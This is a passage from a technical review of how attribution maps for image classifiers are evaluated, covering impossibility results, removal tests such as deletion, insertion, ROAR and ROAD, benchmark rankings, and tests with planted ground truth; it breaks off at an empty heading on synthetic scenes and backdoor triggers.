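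Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model repeatedly instead. The user defines the question precisely, samples many inputs from the neighbourhood, runs the model on each and counts how often the score behaves as expected. They estimate that this takes about 20,000 evaluations. A standard statistical bound gives a similar number, about 18,400 samples, for estimating a share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Integrated gradients needs far fewer runs of the network.

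The number of model runs needed to test changes directly depends heavily on the question. An engineer checking one particular edit needs only two, one on the original image and one on the edited image. Trying one replacement for each of 49 patches takes 50, including the run on the original. Covering every change within a neighbourhood or every combination of patches takes far more, so a map that reliably narrowed the search would be useful for those questions.

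### Responses to the theorem

Later papers have mostly worked around the theorem. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites it as a reason to build an attribution method that is neither complete nor linear. The proof doesn't apply to such a method, but that doesn't make its maps predictive, since a map of random numbers also violates both axioms.

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, consider the result unsurprising because it allows complex functions. That objection seems weak, since f₂ has only two straight pieces. Their own theorem identifies a different limit, which applies even to simple polynomials. They add up the attributions of a set of features and compare the sum with the change in score when those features alone are present. In the two-region husky example, the face alone, the coat alone and both together each raise the score by 1. If the face's attribution is α and the coat's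 is β, the total error over these three cases is

|1 − α| + |1 − β| + |1 − α − β|

which is at least 1 for any choice of α and β. Giving each region 0.5 predicts the effect of restoring both but underestimates the effect of restoring either one alone.

According to calculations by You and colleagues, the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of features. That total is summed over all subsets of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each new feature, so the error per subset can still be small. In their example of a score made of two overlapping products, 12 features have 4,096 subsets. A map that assigns 0 to every feature has a total error of 32, an average of less than 0.01 per subset, because the score is 0 for nearly all of them.

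They also prove that attributions to groups of features can eliminate the error if the groups match the terms of the polynomial. For the husky score, these attributions could be 1 for the face, 1 for the coat and −1 for the two together. Their Sum-of-Parts framework learns groups of image patches and adds up a classifier's weighted predictions for each group. This creates a new model with its own predictions, so its explanations don't automatically apply to the original classifier.

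### Changing the logits without changing the probabilities

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a problem that affects even questions about infinitesimal changes. Take any function g of the image and add it to the logit of every class. The softmax probabilities stay the same, because the extra factor cancels:

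exp(y_c + g) / Σ_k exp(y_k + g) = exp(y_c) / Σ_k exp(y_k)

However, the gradient of each logit changes from ∇y_c to ∇y_c + ∇g. Since g can be any function, the choice of g can make the logit gradients look like almost anything without changing any decision.

In the husky example, let c be the brightness of a corner of the photograph that the classifier ignores. If we add 3c to the logits of both "husky" and "shih-tzu", the gradient of the husky logit becomes 3 for the corner but stays 0 for the face and the coat because of saturation. The map then highlights only the corner, although changing the corner cannot change the classifier's decision. Integrated gradients has the same problem when applied to the logit, because linearity adds the map of 3c to the original map.

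*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a classifier trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, heat maps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever class the network assigned to the image, while those computed from the probabilities did not change.

Ordinary training doesn't prevent such a function from arising, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore asked why logit gradients look meaningful. They suspected that the logits also form a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this model. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that strengthened or weakened the implicit image model. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2% with the strengthening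 term and to 74.9% with the weakening one.

They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients with the image's mean colour and measured how much accuracy each network kept. Strengthening the image model improved the result, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The strengthened network's gradients even identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than the standard network's own gradients did. This suggests that a map can do well in such a test because it reflects what objects look like, even if it comes from a different model.

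Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients. Probability gradients avoid the shift, but they are close to zero when a classifier is very confident, and small irregularities can then dominate the map. The difference between two logits, such as husky minus shih-tzu, is often a better starting point. The function g cancels in the subtraction, the gradient doesn't shrink merely because the softmax is near 0 or 1, and the resulting map is contrastive.

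### The conflict between stable maps and useful directions

A user who wants to change a model's decision needs a map that shows a change that would work. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution method recourse sensitive if, whenever some permitted change to the input can achieve the user's goal, moving the input in the direction of the attributions can achieve it too. They call a method robust if its attributions vary continuously with the input, so that a tiny change in the image never changes the map abruptly. They prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can have both properties.

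Their proof idea uses the score f(x) = x². Suppose the user wants to raise the score by at least 0.5 and can move x by at most 1.

1. If x is below −0.25, only lowering x works, so the attribution must be negative.
2. If x is above 0.25, only raising x works, so the attribution must be positive.
3. A continuous attribution must therefore pass through 0 somewhere in between. But both directions work there, and an attribution of 0 points to neither.

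SmoothGrad shows the problem directly. Its attribution for x² is 2x, which is continuous but equals 0 at x = 0.

Fokkema and colleagues also simulate a photo checker that rejects a picture if the contrast between the person and the background is too low, measuring contrast as the squared difference between their average brightnesses. For one rejected picture, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all gave a map of zeros, although darkening the background would have got it accepted. SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative value, and one version of LIME, which fits a simple linear model to altered copies of the image, gave every pixel a large positive one. Neither map shows how to get the picture accepted, because changing the brightness of every pixel equally leaves the contrast unchanged.

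The conflict depends on reading the map as a direction for changing pixels. Integrated gradients measures a pixel's contribution relative to a baseline, and a positive value was never meant to indicate that the pixel should be increased. Someone who picks a region to edit and lets another program choose the new content only needs to know where to edit. In the railway example, a map that always marked the background would be perfectly stable and still useful for this. A map of zeros would show neither where to edit nor how to change the pixels.

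Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving users several options, such as "make the background darker" and "make it lighter", since a set of options can change more smoothly than a single direction. They also show that stability and recourse are compatible if the inputs the model accepts form a convex set, meaning any blend of two accepted inputs is also accepted. Image classifiers are unlikely to meet this condition. When the two goals conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first. Counterfactual edits provide recourse whenever a permitted change exists, but they can differ sharply between nearly identical images.

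### A 2026 claim about correlated features

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are correlated. "Complete" has a different meaning here, which is that the ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. "Stable" means that the ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model from a different random seed.

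The core proof starts with two features so interchangeable that some training runs rely more on the first and others more on the second. A ranking without ties must place one above the other. If that order stays the same across runs, it is wrong for the runs that rely more on the lower-ranked feature. Averaging over many trained models makes the ranking stable, but the two features must then be tied.

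The preprint dates from May 2026, and its evidence comes mostly from tabular data and models built from decision trees. It reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also checks its theorems with proof software, which shows that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but not that the assumptions describe image classifiers. The preprint is wrong to say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity incompatible, since integrated gradients satisfies both.

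The assumptions fit images poorly. Caraker and colleagues rank features by their overall importance to a model, whereas an attribution map concerns one image. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but the pixel at a given position can show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in the next, so its overall rank means little. More importantly, someone who wants to explain a particular network doesn't need the map to stay the same after retraining. If one network recognises huskies by the face and another by the coat, faithful maps of the two should differ.

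Maps can also vary a lot between retrained neural networks. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the attribution maps of networks that differed in their random seed. The networks all performed well, but they may still compute different functions, so the low correlation could reflect real differences between them, errors in the maps, or both.

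## Tests that remove or restore pixels

The proofs above concern what a method can guarantee across many possible models. A removal test checks one map of one trained network.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the two standard versions, deletion and insertion, in 2018. Deletion has four steps:

1. Compute the map for a class, usually the one the model predicts, and rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
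2. Replace the top few percent with a fill, such as black, and run the model on the result.
3. Replace the next few percent as well, and continue until nothing of the photograph remains.
4. Plot the probability of the class against the share of pixels replaced, and take the area under the curve.

A small area under the deletion curve is good because it means the score fell early. Insertion, for which a large area is good, starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and restores the photograph's pixels in the same order.

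Suppose a photograph of a husky consists of five equal regions, and the map ranks them as face, coat, legs, grass and sky. These made-up probabilities give the following curves:

| Share of the image replaced (deletion) or restored (insertion) | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, probability of "husky" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.325 |
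| Insertion, probability of "husky" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.661 |

Each step contributes its width times the average of the values at its two ends. The first deletion step contributes 0.2 × (0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.15, and the five steps add up to 0.325. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) instead defines the area as a plain average over the points, which would give 0.35 if it included both ends. Areas from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same steps and the same fill.

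Deletion measures whether the top regions are necessary, and insertion measures whether they are sufficient. The face in the two-region husky example is sufficient but not necessary. If both tests fill missing pixels the same way, the insertion curve is the deletion curve of the reversed ranking, read backwards. Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so neither can check completeness. For example, a map with the values 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 gets the same areas under the curves as one with 100, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

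### The off-distribution objection

The main objection to removing pixels is that the network's score may fall because the altered image is unlike its training images, even if the removed pixels held no important evidence.

This matters more because it doesn't affect all methods equally. The layout of the holes depends on the map. Integrated gradients tends to scatter its highest values over many separate pixels, so deletion leaves tiny holes that damage texture across the image. Grad-CAM produces a smooth blob, so deletion removes one compact piece and leaves the rest intact.

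*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, comes from a 2026 workshop at CVPR, a computer vision conference. It included a variant of integrated gradients that integrates along random directions, as a lower bound for the other methods. On ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet-50, this variant had the worst insertion area of the eleven methods (0.149) and Grad-CAM had the best (0.630). On deletion, where lower is better, Grad-CAM had the worst score (0.165) and the random variant scored about half that (0.082). The random variant still uses the network's gradients, so it isn't pure noise, but its low deletion score seems more likely to come from the scattered holes left in the image than from a better choice of pixels.

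Zhang and McMillan used cosine similarity to compare the last feature block's activations for images partly restored during insertion with those for the intact photograph. A similarity of 1 means the activations point in the same direction. In VGG16, the similarity was 0.64 for a variant of Grad-CAM and only 0.26 for integrated gradients. The scattered pixels highlighted by integrated gradients evidently put the network in a state quite unlike the one that produced the prediction.

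The score a model gives a fully blank image can also distort these areas. For breast ultrasound images, Kowsar and colleagues report a deletion area of 0.915 for the plain gradient, higher than its insertion area of 0.855. Removing pixels barely lowered the score, probably because the network assigned even a blank image to the same class. Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), add that a model with only two classes tends towards a probability of 0.5 on an unreadable image, whereas a model with many classes can go much lower, and they warn against comparing areas between such tasks.

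### Retraining the network on the altered images

Hooker, Erhan, Kindermans and Kim introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 to address the objection that images with pixels removed are off-distribution for the network being tested. ROAR computes an attribution map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with a constant colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. The altered test images are no longer off-distribution for this network, because it was trained on images altered in the same way. If its accuracy on them falls sharply, the maps identified pixels that mattered. A random ranking serves as the control.

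Several popular methods, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, did no better than the random ranking. Variants of SmoothGrad that square the noisy gradients or take their variance did better. Klein and colleagues later applied SmoothGrad and the variance-based method, VarGrad, to five other attribution methods and found no substantial gain in faithfulness. They didn't retrain any networks, though, so their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one. In the retraining test by Kim and colleagues, the path methods did score differently from one another.

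ROAR has its own flaw, which is that it tests a retrained network instead of the one being explained. Suppose the original network recognises huskies by the face alone, although the coat would do equally well. A faithful map marks the face. ROAR removes the faces, the new network learns to use the coats, and accuracy hardly changes, so the faithful map looks no better than a random one. ROAR measures how much information about the class the images lose when the marked pixels are removed, which depends more on the images than on the original network.

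Retraining also lets a network learn the class from the shape of the removed region. If a map of a handwritten 7 marks exactly the pen stroke, removing those pixels leaves a hole in the shape of a 7. A network trained on such images can recognise the digit from the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly because it is precise.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Comparing ten attribution methods at five removal levels requires 50 training runs, not counting repeats to average out random variation.

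### Filling the holes so that they don't show

Rong, Leemann and colleagues analysed this leakage in 2022 and concluded that the shape of the removed area strongly affects the results of removal tests. Training a classifier on the masks alone can reveal the leakage. If the classifier predicts the class better than chance, the mask shapes carry information about the class.

The ROAD ("remove and debias") test makes removed pixels harder to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. For example, if the outer two pixels in a row of four have brightness 0.2 and 0.8 and the inner two are missing, the missing pixels become 0.4 and 0.6 before the noise is added, because each must equal the average of the pixels on either side. ROAD then runs the original network on the filled images and records its accuracy as the share of removed pixels grows. Because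 ROAD doesn't retrain the network, it tests the one the user cares about and needs only a small fraction of the computation that ROAR does.

Klein and colleagues found that the amount of noise needs careful tuning for each network. With a poor setting, the network classified either all the altered images correctly or none of them.

The fill also has limits that tuning can't remove. Interpolating across a large hole produces a smooth smudge that still doesn't look like a photograph. The fill can also preserve part of the evidence. If the method fills a hole in a striped coat from the surrounding fur, the stripes disappear but the average colour stays, so the test measures only the effect of losing the stripes.

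### How the settings change the ranking

Klein and colleagues built the largest benchmark so far, LATEC. It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics on images, 3D scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three networks for each type of data. The image part uses ImageNet, retinal scans and aerial photographs, with ResNet50, EfficientNet and a vision transformer. Of the 20 metrics, 11 measure faithfulness, and most of those remove or restore parts of the input. The benchmark produced about 327,000 maps, but each of the 7,560 combinations was scored on only 50 examples.

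The table shows how some of the methods ranked on image data, where 1 is the best of 17.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Region perturbation | IROF | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 14 |
| Expected gradients | 4 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 8 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 17 |
| Plain gradient | 9 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 13 |
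| Grad-CAM | 12 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Score-CAM | 13 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 15 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The tests in the columns differ in how much of the image they change at each step and what they replace pixels with. Deletion removes 50 pixels at a time, and insertion restores 50 at a time, starting from a blurred copy of the image. Region perturbation replaces square patches, 14 pixels wide for ImageNet, with random values. IROF replaces segments of similar-looking pixels with the mean colour. ROAD fills in removed pixels with its noisy interpolation.

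Deletion and insertion largely agree, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across all 17 methods. The correlation is about 0 between deletion and IROF, and −0.18 between deletion and ROAD. For example, deletion ranks integrated gradients above Grad-CAM, while ROAD ranks it below. The ranks don't show how much of this disagreement comes from how the tests fill in removed pixels, because the tests also differ in other ways, such as ROAD recording accuracy while deletion records a probability.

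The size of the patch a test replaces can change how well a method ranks. Occlusion slides a blank square over the image and records how much the score drops at each position. It ranks third under region perturbation, which also replaces squares, but 15th under deletion. Klein and colleagues explain that region perturbation nearly repeats the calculation that produced the occlusion map. Deletion needs a ranking of individual pixels, but occlusion gives pixels under the same square similar values.

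The order of removal can reverse a ranking. Zhang and McMillan tested two networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, on ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs. In all four combinations of network and dataset, integrated gradients had the worst insertion area of any method and the best deletion area of the established methods. For VGG16 on ImageNet, it scored 0.098 on insertion against Grad-CAM's 0.453, but 0.039 on deletion against Grad-CAM's 0.102.

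Evidence on the effect of the fill alone is mixed. Unlike *Back to the Baseline*, Elisha and colleagues report that the trends stayed the same when they replaced their default black with blur, uniform noise and several other fills. Kowsar and colleagues ran an ordinary insertion test and a second test that starts with a blurred image, restores regions of it, and measures progress by the information in the image instead of the number of pixels. For the same network and photographs, occlusion ranked ninth of eleven in the ordinary test and second in the other. The blur, the different scale, or both could explain the change.

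### What the large comparisons agree on

DeepLIFT SHAP (4.8) and expected gradients (5.9) had the best average ranks in LATEC's faithfulness tests on images. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over many baselines, and expected gradients does much the same with integrated gradients. LIME came last at 14.7, where a method with random ranks would average 9. Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients as a first choice, partly because it was also the most stable method on images. It came only eighth of 14 in faithfulness on point clouds, however, so their description of it as consistently among the top methods is too generous.

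They also tested whether the faithfulness metrics agree on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. For the 14 methods that work on any network, the metrics did so in 44% of cases on average, ranging from every case for expected gradients to none for occlusion. A study that uses only one or two metrics can therefore rank occlusion almost anywhere.

Kowsar and colleagues compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base (a vision transformer) and CLIP's image encoder, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten collections of medical images. They averaged each method's rank over six metrics, one of which measures stability. SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50 but fell to the bottom group on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM ranked first. Occlusion ranked first on CLIP. They conclude that users should choose a method to suit the network.

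Their overall ranks should be treated with caution. Two of the six metrics, one based on confidence and the other on correct classification, have identical values throughout the detailed results, so the average effectively counts one metric twice. Grad-CAM's average rank for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is 2.67 in the summary, the best of any method, but 4.50 in the detailed results, behind guided backpropagation at 3.83. For medical images, the ViT-Base column uses weights from a different model, MedViT-Base, so the model changed as well as the images.

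On ImageNet, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient have exactly the same insertion and deletion scores in both transformers. This is probably because guided backpropagation changes the backward pass only at ReLUs, which these transformers don't use. The two methods may also give the same result on other networks without ReLUs.

In the LATEC benchmark, by contrast, Klein and colleagues found that most rankings carry over from one network to another, except those of LRP and the methods related to Grad-CAM. The two benchmarks conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Grad-CAM's rank is among those that change most in both. Their results on smoothing do conflict. Kowsar and colleagues found that adding SmoothGrad to integrated gradients raised its insertion area on ResNet-50 from 0.320 to 0.501, whereas Klein and colleagues saw no clear benefit from smoothing.

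Three methods appear in all three comparisons that report insertion and deletion:

| Comparison | Insertion, best first | Deletion, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues, three datasets and three networks | Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, plain gradient | Integrated gradients, plain gradient, Grad-CAM |
| Kowsar and colleagues, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, plain gradient | Integrated gradients, plain gradient, Grad-CAM |
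| Zhang and McMillan, ImageNet, ResNet50 | Grad-CAM, plain gradient, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, plain gradient, Grad-CAM |

The studies rank the methods in the same order on deletion, except on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM narrowly beats integrated gradients (0.138 against 0.143). The order on insertion differs in every study. The agreement on deletion is weak evidence that integrated gradients finds the right pixels, because the scattered holes left by removing the pixels it selects would produce the same order in every study.

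All these tests track the score of a single class, so they can't show whether a map explains why a model chose husky rather than shih-tzu. Elisha and colleagues designed four metrics for contrastive questions like this one and for questions about groups of classes, and used them to test ten attribution methods across four architectures and three datasets. They took the groups from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

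One of the four, the Contrastive Contrastivity Score, starts from a map of why the model prefers class B to class A. It removes the top 10% to 90% of pixels in steps and takes the area under the curve of p_A − p_B, the difference between the two class probabilities. Suppose the model gives "husky" (B) 0.7 and "shih-tzu" (A) 0.2, a difference of −0.5. If removing the marked region lowers "husky" to 0.2 and raises "shih-tzu" to 0.5, the difference becomes +0.3 and the score rises.

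The metric improves on tests that track only one class, but it can reward a map that isn't contrastive. For example, removing the entire dog would bring both probabilities close to 0, which raises the difference between them from −0.5 to about 0. Only a positive difference shows that the removed region supported "husky" while the remaining pixels still favour "shih-tzu".

Segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, need a further check because attribution can extend outside the region being explained. Tests on two standard collections, Pascal VOC and SBD, showed a trade-off between faithfulness and stability that people miss when they judge the maps by eye. Combining gradient maps with evidence from altering whole regions improved the deletion results but required extra runs of the model.

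### When the output survives by another route

These tests could mislead even if the removed pixels were filled in perfectly. Zhang and McMillan show that a model can assign a partly masked image its original class by using internal features that contributed little when it classified the full photograph. They call this pathway rerouting.

To produce it, they built Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), which optimises the insertion curve directly. EQO uses gradient descent to find five nested masks that replace between 10% and 90% of the image and raise the class logit. The attribution map is the average of these masks. If a high insertion area proved that a map was faithful, this map should be the most faithful.

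They then measured how much the result depends on the features behind the original prediction:

1. Run the network on the intact photograph and switch off one channel of a late layer, choosing the channel whose loss lowers the probability most.
2. Continue until the probability has fallen to half its original value.
3. Repeat the insertion test with those channels switched off.
4. Divide the new area by the normal one to get the ratio ρ.

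A high ρ means the score persists without the channels that supported the original prediction. As a control, Zhang and McMillan switched off the same number of randomly chosen channels, which left about 99.5% of the area intact.

| ImageNet | VGG16: insertion | VGG16: deletion | VGG16: ρ | ResNet50: insertion | ResNet50: deletion | ResNet50: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
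| RISE, which averages random masks | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Extremal Perturbation, which optimises a mask | 0.473 | 0.130 | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.149 | 0.408 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |

EQO had by far the best insertion area and the worst deletion area. It kept about 80% of its insertion area without the important channels, while the established methods kept roughly 40%.

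A further check replaced the photograph with an all-black image. EQO still found masks that made the network output a requested class for 93% to 100% of the classes tested, depending on the network. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the network must have been responding to patterns that EQO had created in the masks.

Zhang and McMillan propose a remedy, ClipGrad, which blocks any gradient that would push an internal activation further from its value for the intact photograph. With its strictest version, the success rate on black images fell to about 0.1%, and ρ fell into the range of the established methods. The insertion area remained higher than Grad-CAM's.

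No single check caught every failure. A looser version of ClipGrad had an unremarkable ρ of 0.424 on VGG16 but produced the requested class from black images 95% of the time. On a vision transformer, where the test masks image patches instead of channels, EQO's ratio of 0.453 was slightly lower than those of two established methods, although its success rate on black images was 99.5%.

The results are stronger evidence against optimising for insertion than against earlier rankings. None of the established methods in the channel test had a ρ close to EQO's, including Extremal Perturbation, which also finds its masks by optimisation. A high insertion area is better evidence when the method was not tuned for the insertion test.

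Whether rerouting counts as a failure also depends on what the test is meant to measure. If a network can recognise a husky by its face or its coat, it may classify an image showing only the coat as "husky" through channels that contributed little before masking. The coat is still sufficient for that classification, and insertion is meant to measure sufficiency. This reasoning doesn't apply to the black images, because the masks created the evidence in them. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that every partly masked image changes the network's internal state, and that their measures can rank methods but can't show that a particular map is correct. They tested black, blurred and plain-coloured fills, and leave open whether ROAD's interpolation would make rerouting harder.

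## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

In some tests, researchers build the data or the model so that only one image region can determine the output. They then compute an attribution map and check whether it marks that region. These tests leave the image intact, whereas in removal tests researchers infer which pixels matter from the model's response to a damaged image, and the damage itself can change that response.

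It is hard to make sure that only one region can decide the output, because even when a planted mark predicts the label perfectly, a network may find something else that works equally well. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on synthetic images in which objects in the centre and at the edge determined the label. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data while using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map of this network would leave out the central objects and so fail a test that required them.

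### Marks that decide the label

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, deal with this problem by making the rest of the image useless:

1. Take photographs of two bird species. Keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise.
2. Add a mark, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network on these images and check that it is more accurate than any network that ignores the mark could be.
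4. Add up the absolute attributions inside the region where the mark can appear, and divide by the total for the whole image.

With r = 0.5 the labels are random, so a network that doesn't use the mark gets about half of them right. Each pair of species has 200 test images, and the chance of getting 95% of them right by luck is below 1 in 10⁴³. The region in step 4 covers the same place in unmarked images, because a network can use the absence of a mark as evidence for the negative class.

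Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of similar species with five kinds of mark: watermarks, blur, pixel noise, brightness changes and hue shifts. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy. No method consistently placed nearly all its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image, where an even spread would place 40%. The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead a user about the reason for a negative prediction.

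Zhou and colleagues expected a score close to 100%, which is too strict for a map of the class score. High accuracy shows that the mark decides the class, but other pixels can still affect the class score. Suppose the class score is 2m + g, where m is 1 if the mark is present and −1 if not, and g is 1 or −1 depending on the grass. The sign of the class score always matches m, so the classifier makes no errors. But relative to a baseline of zero for both m and g, a faithful map gives the grass a third of the total.

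In these experiments, a network's accuracy rises during training only because it relies more on the mark, so the share of attribution on the mark should rise too. The only clear rise was for SHAP with watermarks. Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the marks were, and none of the methods reliably found the faint ones, which a person is most likely to miss.

They then raised r, so that the original photograph became informative again. The Shapley value gives a lower limit for the mark's share of a perfect classifier's accuracy. Accuracy is 0.5 with no information, 1 with the mark and at most r with the photograph alone. Averaging over the two orders in which the mark and the photograph can arrive gives the mark at least

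½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = ½(1.5 − r)

of the total gain of 0.5, which is a share of at least 1.5 − r. With r = 0.8, the mark should get 70% or more. SHAP's attribution to the mark fell as expected with rising r for watermarks, but not for the other kinds of mark. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because the limit concerns accuracy over a whole dataset, while a SHAP map divides up the score of one image.

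### A block that carries no information

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested gradients on images made of two stacked blocks. One block held a handwritten digit that determined the label, and the other held a pattern unrelated to the label. When the digit could be at the top or the bottom, the gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks, whereas those of networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the image mostly highlighted the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients of ordinarily trained networks no longer highlighted the pattern.

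A linear model shows how this can happen. Because the digit can be in either block, the model needs the same weights w for both, and its score is w·(upper block) + w·(lower block). The pattern adds the same constant to the score of every image, so it cannot affect which class the model predicts. But the gradient is w in both blocks, so the map shows the outline of a digit in the block that doesn't contain one.

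The gradient is correct here, since changing the pattern's pixels would change the score, but it would be wrong to conclude that the highlighted block held evidence for the prediction. Integrated gradients would not highlight the block if the baseline contained the same pattern in the same place, because the values of those pixels would not change along the path from the baseline to the image.

### Grids of photographs

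A grid test tiles ordinary photographs of different classes into a single picture, instead of planting marks in an image. It then computes the attribution map for one of the classes and checks how much of the attribution falls on the matching photograph. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) used such grids to evaluate a network that computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that depend on the image. The terms of that sum serve as the network's own attribution map.

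Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, used grids of 2 by 2 ImageNet photographs, each of which the network had classified with at least 99% confidence on its own. The score for cell i is

L_i = (positive attribution in cell i) / (positive attribution in the whole grid)

The score is the share of the map's attribution that falls in the right one of four cells. If the cells receive 6, 2, 1 and 1 units and the first is the right one, the score is 0.6. A perfect map scores 1, and an even spread scores 0.25.

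The right answer for a grid of photographs isn't known in advance if one photograph contains evidence for another's class. In one grid with two kinds of dog, Rao and colleagues found that the logit for the upper-left dog also depended on the lower-right dog, so a map that marked both dogs might have been faithful.

DiFull runs each photograph in a grid through the convolutional layers separately and connects each class score to the features of only one cell. No pixel in the other cells can affect that score, so any attribution there is an error. The upper left and lower right cells also show the same class, which exposes methods that mark everything resembling the class. A milder version, DiPart, lets a little information cross the borders between cells. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), the original version of the study, reports that DiFull and DiPart give very similar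 results for networks whose late features each depend on a small area of the image.

Grad-CAM failed on one such grid, where it marked a butterfly in a disconnected cell. This probably happened because Grad-CAM averages gradients, a step that Draelos and Carin criticised. It gives a channel that responds to butterflies one weight for the whole grid and applies that weight to every butterfly in the picture. HiResCAM would give the disconnected butterfly zero, because the gradient is zero throughout its cell.

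The plain gradient and integrated gradients always pass DiFull, because a pixel with no connection to the score has a gradient of zero in every image. DiFull therefore tests little more than the dummy axiom, which requires that pixels the model ignores get no credit. A method can pass and still divide the credit badly among the pixels of the photograph that the score depends on.

Rao and colleagues also found that some apparent differences between methods arose because researchers usually compute their maps at different layers. Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, which is easier than explaining the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied every method at the same layer, the differences between some methods essentially disappeared. LRP could outperform all the other methods, but only with rules carefully chosen for the network.

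### A network with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues gained still more control by setting every weight in a network themselves. Their network has 17 layers and receives images of coloured patches on a plain background. It counts the pixels of each colour and predicts the most common one. To recognise a whole number N, it uses

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x)), where I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

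For whole numbers, I_{>i}(x) is 1 if x exceeds i and 0 otherwise, so I_N(x) is 1 only at x = N. A colour detector adds three of these units, one each for red, green and blue, then subtracts 2, so its ReLU outputs 1 only if all three values match. After the softmax, pixels of the target colour raise the class's output and pixels of rival colours lower it, so the correct sign of every attribution is also known.

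Zhang and colleagues scored each map by F1, which combines the share of the map's attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of those pixels' importance that the map recovers. They required an F1 of at least 0.5.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Pass only if the baseline has the background's exact colour |
| DeepSHAP, a SHAP method built on DeepLIFT | Passes if the sign is ignored, fails for positive or negative evidence alone |
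| LIME | Fails with one way of dividing the image into segments, passes with two others |
| Grad-CAM | Passes for positive evidence, against a smoothed answer key |

The background was dark grey, with a value of 20 out of 255 in each channel. Changing the baseline from black to this grey was enough for integrated gradients to pass. This improvement was partly guaranteed, because integrated gradients with the grey baseline assigns zero attribution to the background regardless of what the network does, so all the attribution must fall on the patches.

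The network also let Zhang and colleagues check removal tests directly. They made it respond erratically to colours outside its design, much as a trained network may respond to unfamiliar images. The rank correlation between the methods' insertion results and their true accuracy then fell from 0.42 to 0.02.

### Synthetic scenes and backdoor triggers

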